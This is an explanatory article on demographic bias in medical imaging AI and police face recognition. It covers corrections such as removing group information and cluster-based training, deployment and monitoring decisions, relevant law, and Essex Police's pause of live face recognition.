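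Suppose that 10% of group A and 40% of group B are ill, and the model flags 25% of each. In every 100 people, it must miss at least 15 ill people in B and wrongly flag at least 15 healthy people in A. More generally,

error rate in A + error rate in B ≥ |disease rate in A − disease rate in B|

The errors could also fall entirely on one group.

A developer can avoid this by matching the groups separately among ill people and among healthy people, which equalises the miss rates and the false alarm rates. But this causes the calibration problem described above and can hide real differences in how ill people are. If group B's patients tend to arrive with more advanced disease, the model may have to represent a severe case in B the same way as a moderate case in A.

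Matching whole groups fails when the new hospital has different disease rates. Matching groups separately among ill people and among healthy people still works in that case if the disease looks the same in the images, but a different scanner may change how it looks.

Parikh and colleagues tested both kinds on five collections of written records and two chest X-ray tasks from CheXpert. They removed half of the positive cases from one group (women, in the X-ray tasks) to make outcome rates differ more between groups. The table shows the X-ray results and the most extreme result from the written records. The calibration gap is the difference between groups in how far average predicted risk is from the actual rate.

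| Data | Training | AUC | Gap in error rates | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch records | Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Dutch records | Whole groups matched | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Dutch records | Matched by outcome | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| X-rays, fluid inside the lungs | Ordinary | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| X-rays, fluid inside the lungs | Whole groups matched | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
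| X-rays, fluid inside the lungs | Matched by outcome | 0.83 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | Whole groups matched | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| X-rays, enlarged heart | Matched by outcome | 0.84 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

Matching whole groups widened the gap in error rates in four of the five sets of written records, so the claim that removal creates new bias is well supported for them. On the X-rays, matching roughly halved the gap in error rates but worsened calibration, so whether the claim holds there depends on which of the two the buyer cares about more.

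### How far the two findings conflict

Yang and colleagues found that models encoding less demographic information stayed fairer in other hospitals, while Parikh and colleagues warn against removing it. These findings are partly compatible, because neither study erased the information completely. In the X-ray experiments by Parikh and colleagues, a probe's AUC for predicting sex fell from 0.98 to between 0.60 and 0.64, still better than guessing. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies saw benefits because removal was incomplete, and they advise limiting the information to the smallest amount that keeps predictions accurate and fair. Yang and colleagues also accept that a model should keep some information about an attribute that helps cause the disease, such as sex in breast cancer.

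Both studies found smaller error gaps but worse calibration on X-rays after correction. Parikh and colleagues didn't test an X-ray model in another hospital, so their results don't contradict the finding about which models transfer best.

Yang and colleagues treat the amount of demographic information a model encodes as a warning sign. Across their models, this amount correlated with the fairness gap between age groups in "no finding" predictions (0.82) and between sexes in predictions of collapsed lungs (0.59). Parikh and colleagues object that a model can encode a patient's group simply because signs of disease differ between groups. The earlier experiments on encoding and use showed that a probe can't distinguish this from a model using the group as a shortcut. The rule for choosing a model may work only because the corrections that reduce encoding also reduce the use of shortcuts.

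Jones and Glocker help explain why removing group information from a model might do more good after the model moves to a new hospital than before. They prove that removing information an ordinary model would have used does harm when the test data match the training data, because the information improves predictions there. Removing it can be harmless only if the link between group and disease was misleading and disappears in the new setting.

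They then trained models on biased versions of medical datasets and tested them on unbiased ones. Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group without harming the other when groups were easy to recognise from the image, but it made accuracy substantially worse for both when groups were hard to recognise. Chest X-rays reveal age, sex and race very clearly, which fits the good results for adversarial removal on X-rays. Removal would be riskier for sex in retinal photographs, where a network distinguished men from women with an AUC of only 0.64. Because each test used an altered version of the same dataset, the results support the explanation but don't show what happens in a real second hospital.

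Whether removal is a good idea depends on why the group and the disease are linked and whether that link also exists at the new hospital.

### Corrections without demographic labels

Many hospitals don't have the group labels that these corrections require, and combining several attributes soon leaves too few images in each group. In May 2026, Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, proposed forming the groups from the images themselves. A trained network turns each image into a list of numbers, and software sorts the images into clusters with similar numbers. A standard statistical criterion chooses how many clusters to use, which was seven for the skin collection HAM10000. The developer then applies an existing correction as if each cluster were a demographic group. For example, training can minimise

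average loss + λ × max(R₁, R₂, ..., R_K)

where R₁ is the average loss in the first cluster and K is the number of clusters.

Masroor and colleagues compared training on clusters with training on recorded demographic groups, using HAM10000, Fitzpatrick17k and a collection of mammograms. With the best-performing correction, FairDi, using clusters raised the average AUC of the worst-off demographic group from 0.851 to 0.869 and narrowed the gap in AUC between groups from 0.082 to 0.067. Overall AUC also rose slightly, so the gap didn't narrow just because results got worse for the better-off groups. Clusters also narrowed the gap for four other methods, but widened it for FaMI, from 0.095 to 0.106.

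The researchers prove that if every demographic group consists of whole clusters, no group's loss can be higher than the worst cluster's. Their own clusters don't meet this condition. In HAM10000, men made up between 39% and 70% of each cluster, so every cluster contained both sexes. The average loss in a mixed cluster can hide poor performance on one group, just as a benchmark average can.

The clusters seem to capture something medically important, since the share of malignant images ranged from 0% to 66% across them. That may be why the method helped, but it also means the correction partly balances easy and hard diagnoses instead of groups of people. The gaps are also imprecise, because the HAM10000 test set had only about 1,000 images, which the researchers split into as many as eight groups by age and sex.

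A developer would still need demographic labels on a test set to find out whether the method had helped a particular group. All three tests used held-back images from the same collections as the training images, so they don't show whether the smaller gaps would last in a new hospital.

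## Deciding whether to deploy and what to monitor

Once a hospital knows a model's error rates for each group, it can estimate how many people those errors would harm. Suppose a clinic screens 10,000 people and 200 of them are ill. The model missed 10% of ill patients on the benchmark, so the clinic expects it to miss 20. But 30% of the clinic's patients belong to a group the benchmark left out, and the model misses 30% of ill patients in that group. If the disease is equally common in both groups, the number of missed cases is

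140 × 10% + 60 × 30% = 14 + 18 = 32

The left-out group makes up 30% of the patients and suffers more than half of the missed cases.

Whether 32 missed cases is too many depends on how many the clinic would miss without the model. Suppose its doctors miss 20% of ill patients in the rest of the population and 25% in the left-out group, or 43 cases in all. The model would then miss 11 fewer cases than the doctors overall, but three more in the left-out group.

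Besides using the model as it is or refusing it, the clinic can lower the model's threshold or add a second reader. In the table, doctors and the model each wrongly flag 5% of healthy people. The lower threshold is set so that the model misses 10% of cases in the left-out group, assuming bell-curve scores as in the earlier examples. The second reader is a doctor who checks every image from the left-out group that the model clears and catches half of the missed cases.

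| Choice | Missed, other patients | Missed, left-out group | Total missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors only | 28 | 15 | 43 | 490 |
| Model for everyone | 14 | 18 | 32 | 490 |
| Model for other patients, doctors for the left-out group | 14 | 15 | 29 | 490 |
| Model for everyone, second reader for the left-out group | 14 | 9 | 23 | 630 |
| Model with a lower threshold for the left-out group | 14 | 6 | 20 | 894 |
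| Model with a lower threshold for everyone | 3 | 6 | 9 | 1,836 |

To compare these, the clinic has to decide how bad each error is:

expected harm = missed cases × harm of a miss + false alarms × harm of a false alarm

Lowering the threshold only for the left-out group finds 12 more cases than using the model at the original threshold for everyone, but it causes 404 more false alarms, about 34 for each extra case. Lowering it for everyone else as well causes about 85 more false alarms for each further case found. Both changes may be worthwhile if a false alarm means a second scan and a miss means an untreated cancer, but perhaps neither is if a false alarm means a lung biopsy.

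The second reader causes only about 16 false alarms per extra case, but a doctor has to read about 2,800 more images. The doctor should read them without seeing the model's answer, because clinicians tend to follow advice even when it is wrong.

Limiting the model to patients the benchmark included causes no extra false alarms and leaves nobody worse off than before, but it gives the left-out group no benefit. The limit is easiest to apply when it follows something the clinic already records reliably, such as age or scanner type.

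### Testing locally before acting on the results

The 30% miss rate may be very uncertain. If it came from 30 ill patients, the 95% interval runs from about 17% to 48%, so the model could miss from 10 to 29 people in the left-out group. The doctors miss 15, so the clinic can't tell whether the model or the doctors are better for these patients.

Before deciding whether to deploy the model, a clinic can run a silent trial to estimate how often it misses disease in a group the benchmark left out. The clinic runs the model on every image and stores its predictions, but nobody sees them until the trial ends. Measuring a 30% miss rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 81 ill patients from the group, which means screening 13,500 people.

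Waiting also harms patients, because while the clinic screens those 13,500 people without the model, its doctors miss about 19 patients outside the left-out group whom the model would have found. The clinic could avoid most of these misses by using the model for the other patients straight away and running it silently for the left-out group, provided it has good evidence that the 10% miss rate holds locally.

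Refusing to deploy a model makes more sense when it does worse than current care for most people, or when nobody can measure how well it performs. Refusing is also easier to justify when the people harmed get little in return. A patient who risks a missed diagnosis may also benefit from the screening, but a passer-by whom police stop because of a false match gets no direct benefit from the search that produced it. In that case, adding up harms and benefits across everybody gives a weaker argument for deployment.

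### Separate thresholds for separate groups

A lower threshold for the left-out group brings its miss rate down to everyone else's. But that threshold would also have flagged 11 of the 14 patients missed in the rest of the population. Any of those 11 could complain that the clinic would have followed up the same score if it had recorded them in the left-out group.

That complaint has some legal force. Britain's Equality Act 2010 bans service providers from treating people less favourably because of their race or sex, and a good motive is usually no defence. The clinic could reply that the same score means a different chance of disease in each group, or that a lower threshold isn't clearly better treatment because it also leads to more unnecessary tests. A hospital should take legal advice before relying on either reply. Lowering the threshold for everyone avoids the problem but causes 942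 more false alarms.

To set a separate threshold for each group, the clinic has to know each patient's group and have enough cases from it. People of mixed ancestry may not fit any of the categories. The clinic also has to set every threshold again when the software changes.

To apply a different match threshold to each racial group, police cameras would have to guess the race of every passer-by, which would be intrusive and add errors. Since most false matches are between people of the same group, a force could instead set a stricter threshold for particular watchlist photos. Essex Police (2026) already tell staff to consider adjusting the threshold for an individual photo. But doing this by ethnicity would explicitly treat people differently by race, and the software would miss more wanted or missing people from the group with the stricter threshold.

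### What the law requires

The main British rule is the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had breached this duty because it had never taken reasonable steps to find out, directly or through independent testing, whether its live face recognition software was biased by race or sex. The force had to check even though nobody had proved that the software was biased and the manufacturer wouldn't reveal its training data. The court also held that having an officer review each match wasn't enough to meet the duty.

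NHS hospitals owe the same duty. A hospital that buys a model based on its overall accuracy, without asking how accuracy varies by race or sex, would take a similar legal risk.

The EU's AI Act has more specific requirements for high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and police face recognition. Article 10 requires developers to use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, and to examine the data for bias. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life.

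Neither duty applies yet because an amendment postponed both, taking effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Law enforcement systems fall under the first date and medical devices under the second, according to the National Law Review. Until then, medical software must still meet the EU's separate medical device rules. The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should help developers who have avoided recording race because of privacy law.

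The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI devices in January 2025. The draft recommends that manufacturers test on data that reflect the intended patients, report results for relevant groups, and plan how to monitor performance after sale. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, and the agency may have replaced this draft, so it's worth checking before relying on it.

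The British government announced on 4 November 2026 that it intends to write a new law on face recognition. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the Home Office promises specific powers and obligations for public bodies that use the technology, and an independent body that can monitor compliance and enforce standards. The law is still only planned, so for now police have to work within the equality duty, data protection law and human rights law.

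### Monitoring errors nobody reports

A clinic learns about false alarms quickly, because a follow-up test shows that the patient is healthy. It may not learn about a missed case for years, and if it follows up only the people the model flags, its records will show no missed cases.

The clinic can look for missed cases by testing some of the patients the model cleared, but a simple random sample would find few. In the example, the model clears about 2,811 people in the left-out group and 18 of them are ill, so testing 500 at random would find about three. The clinic will usually find more by testing people who scored just below the threshold. If it tests one in five of them at random, each missed case it finds represents about five in that score range. It still needs a smaller sample of people with much lower scores, because a model that relies on a shortcut can give very low scores to people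 who are ill.

When diagnoses take time to confirm, the clinic should compare patients after the same length of follow-up. Otherwise, recent months will look safer than they were, because some missed disease hasn't been found yet. While waiting for confirmed diagnoses, staff can track each group's average model score, the share of its patients the model flags, and the quality of its images. A sudden fall in the share flagged might mean that the model works poorly on images from a new scanner, or just that fewer patients are ill.

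Sometimes nobody finds out whether the model was right. Police, for example, rarely learn that a wanted person walked past a camera unnoticed, but they can add volunteers' photos to the watchlist, send the volunteers past the camera, and count how many the software recognises. A hospital can run a similar test by giving the model images with known diagnoses, as long as the images come from its current scanners.

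The clinic should decide in advance what result will make it stop using the model. Suppose it lowers the threshold so that the model misses 10% of ill people in the left-out group, and about 15 ill people from that group come for screening each quarter. If the clinic stops whenever the model misses four or more of them, it will stop by mistake in about 6% of quarters. If the miss rate goes back up to 30%, it will stop in about 70% of quarters. These figures assume that the clinic eventually identifies every ill patient.

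Someone also needs the authority to act on the rule, and a way to keep treating patients without the model. At Essex Police, a chief officer can veto a deployment beforehand, and camera operators must report concerns about the software to the commander. The force's procedure sets a limit of one false alert per 1,000 faces. This limit is far too loose to serve as an alarm, because an average Essex deployment scans about 34,000 faces and could produce 34 false alerts without exceeding it.

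### Why Essex Police stopped

Essex Police began using live face recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Jennings (2026), in *Equality impact assessment*, reports 2,586,230 faces scanned in 76 deployments, with 350 positive alerts, four false alerts and 120 arrests. Jennings is the officer who authorises the deployments, so this is not an independent review.

The force had started with poor evidence. Computer Weekly reported that it justified its planned threshold with tests of an NEC algorithm it didn't use. The force also cited Corsight's claim that US government tests had found the company's algorithm to be the least biased available. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks* reports that NIST, the US agency in question, held no information to support this. The February 2026 assessment still repeats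 the claim.

Three of the four false alerts came between 18 and 26 August 2025, and the force then stopped its deployments. According to its procedure, the quality of the watchlist photos was to blame. That fits the first of the three, which involved a tiny image that the system should have rejected. The last photo was a large file, but it showed a missing child from the side, and the software gave the false match a score of 75. The force's threshold was 55, and no false match in the National Physical Laboratory's test of the same software scored above 61. A threshold just above 61 would therefore have excluded every false match in that test, but it wouldn't have prevented this error.

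Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes the pause instead to a University of Cambridge study that the force had commissioned. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past police cameras in Chelmsford. The software recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, and its recognition rate was about 10 percentage points higher for Black people than for white people.

A higher recognition rate harms some people and helps others. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, said that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be identified if they are Black. But the watchlists also include missing people at risk of harm, and the software is less likely to recognize those who are white.

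Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that false matches were rare in the study, but four of the six people affected were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the actors. If each false match were equally likely to involve any actor, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The police assessment nevertheless summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification. Six cases are too few to settle whether there was a disparity, but they don't support that summary.

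### Two studies with different answers

The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in recognition rates between groups at the same threshold, but its results resemble Cambridge's. The software recognised 94.3% of Black men and 86.5% of white men, a gap of about three standard errors. The laboratory tested all six combinations of sex and ethnicity together, which makes a gap between two of them harder to detect. However, this was the largest of the 15 possible gaps between pairs of groups, so chance could have exaggerated it. The gap could also be exaggerated because more of the Black volunteers took part on the day when the software worked best for everyone.

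The studies' results differ much more on how often the software recognises people who are on the watchlist. It recognised 89% of volunteers in the laboratory's test and 50.7% in Cambridge's. The laboratory used good watchlist photos taken on the same day as the video, in bright summer weather, while police often have older photos. A check by Essex Police suggests that Cambridge's figure may be closer to real use. After the first false alert, in October 2024, the force ran the footage again at a threshold of 40. The software found the four people it had correctly identified on the day and four more who appeared to be on the watchlist. If those four were real matches, the live system had missed at least half of the people in the footage who were on the watchlist.

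Police can make such checks only until they delete the footage, normally within 31 days. Deleting it protects the privacy of everyone else who walked past, so tests with volunteers are probably a better way to monitor misses.

ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025) record that the force's ethics advisers recommended using both studies and asking the two teams to work together to explain the difference. They also advised regular tests suited to the Essex population.

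### What happened after the pause

The police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against a threshold above 55 because the software would miss more wanted people. He said that lowering the threshold to 51 was "not necessarily worth" it, as this would raise recognition by 1.7% and false alarms by 0.23%. The false-alarm figure appears to come from the laboratory's watchlist of 180,000 photos, about 90 times longer than a typical Essex list. If false and correct alerts changed in the same proportions as in the laboratory, a threshold of 51 would have added about five false alerts and seven correct ones over the 76 deployments. That trade-off is debatable, particularly because Black women had the most false alerts at low thresholds in the laboratory's test.

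The force kept the threshold at 55 and resumed deployments in April 2026. The system now rejects watchlist photos with faces less than 100 pixels wide. Corsight also changed its algorithm to reduce the difference in recognition rates. Neither study measured the changed version's performance, so it needs a new test if police now use it.

Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* gives the company's figures for the next 22 deployments. The software scanned 353,000 faces and produced 173 alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests. There were no false matches, but this is weak evidence of improvement because, at the earlier rate, 353,000 faces would produce about half a false alert on average, and none 58% of the time. Alerts per face were more than three times as frequent as before the pause. Longer watchlists, busier locations or the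 new algorithm could each explain this increase, and the force should find out which.

It is hard to say what was lost because of the pause. Corsight says police couldn't have made the 143 interventions with their previous methods. The campaign group Big Brother Watch cites a Cambridge study that found no noticeable effect on crime during or after deployments. Both could be true, because arresting wanted people doesn't necessarily reduce crime in the area enough to measure.

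Essex Police now reviews its alerts, interventions and outcomes every quarter by age, gender and ethnicity. These reviews could reveal that officers treat some groups differently after an alert, but they can't show whether the software still recognises Black people more often, because they leave out the people it misses and the force doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO asks every force to test routinely for bias, including bias from the make-up of the watchlist. To check the difference Cambridge found, Essex Police would need to repeat the test with volunteers whenever the software changes.
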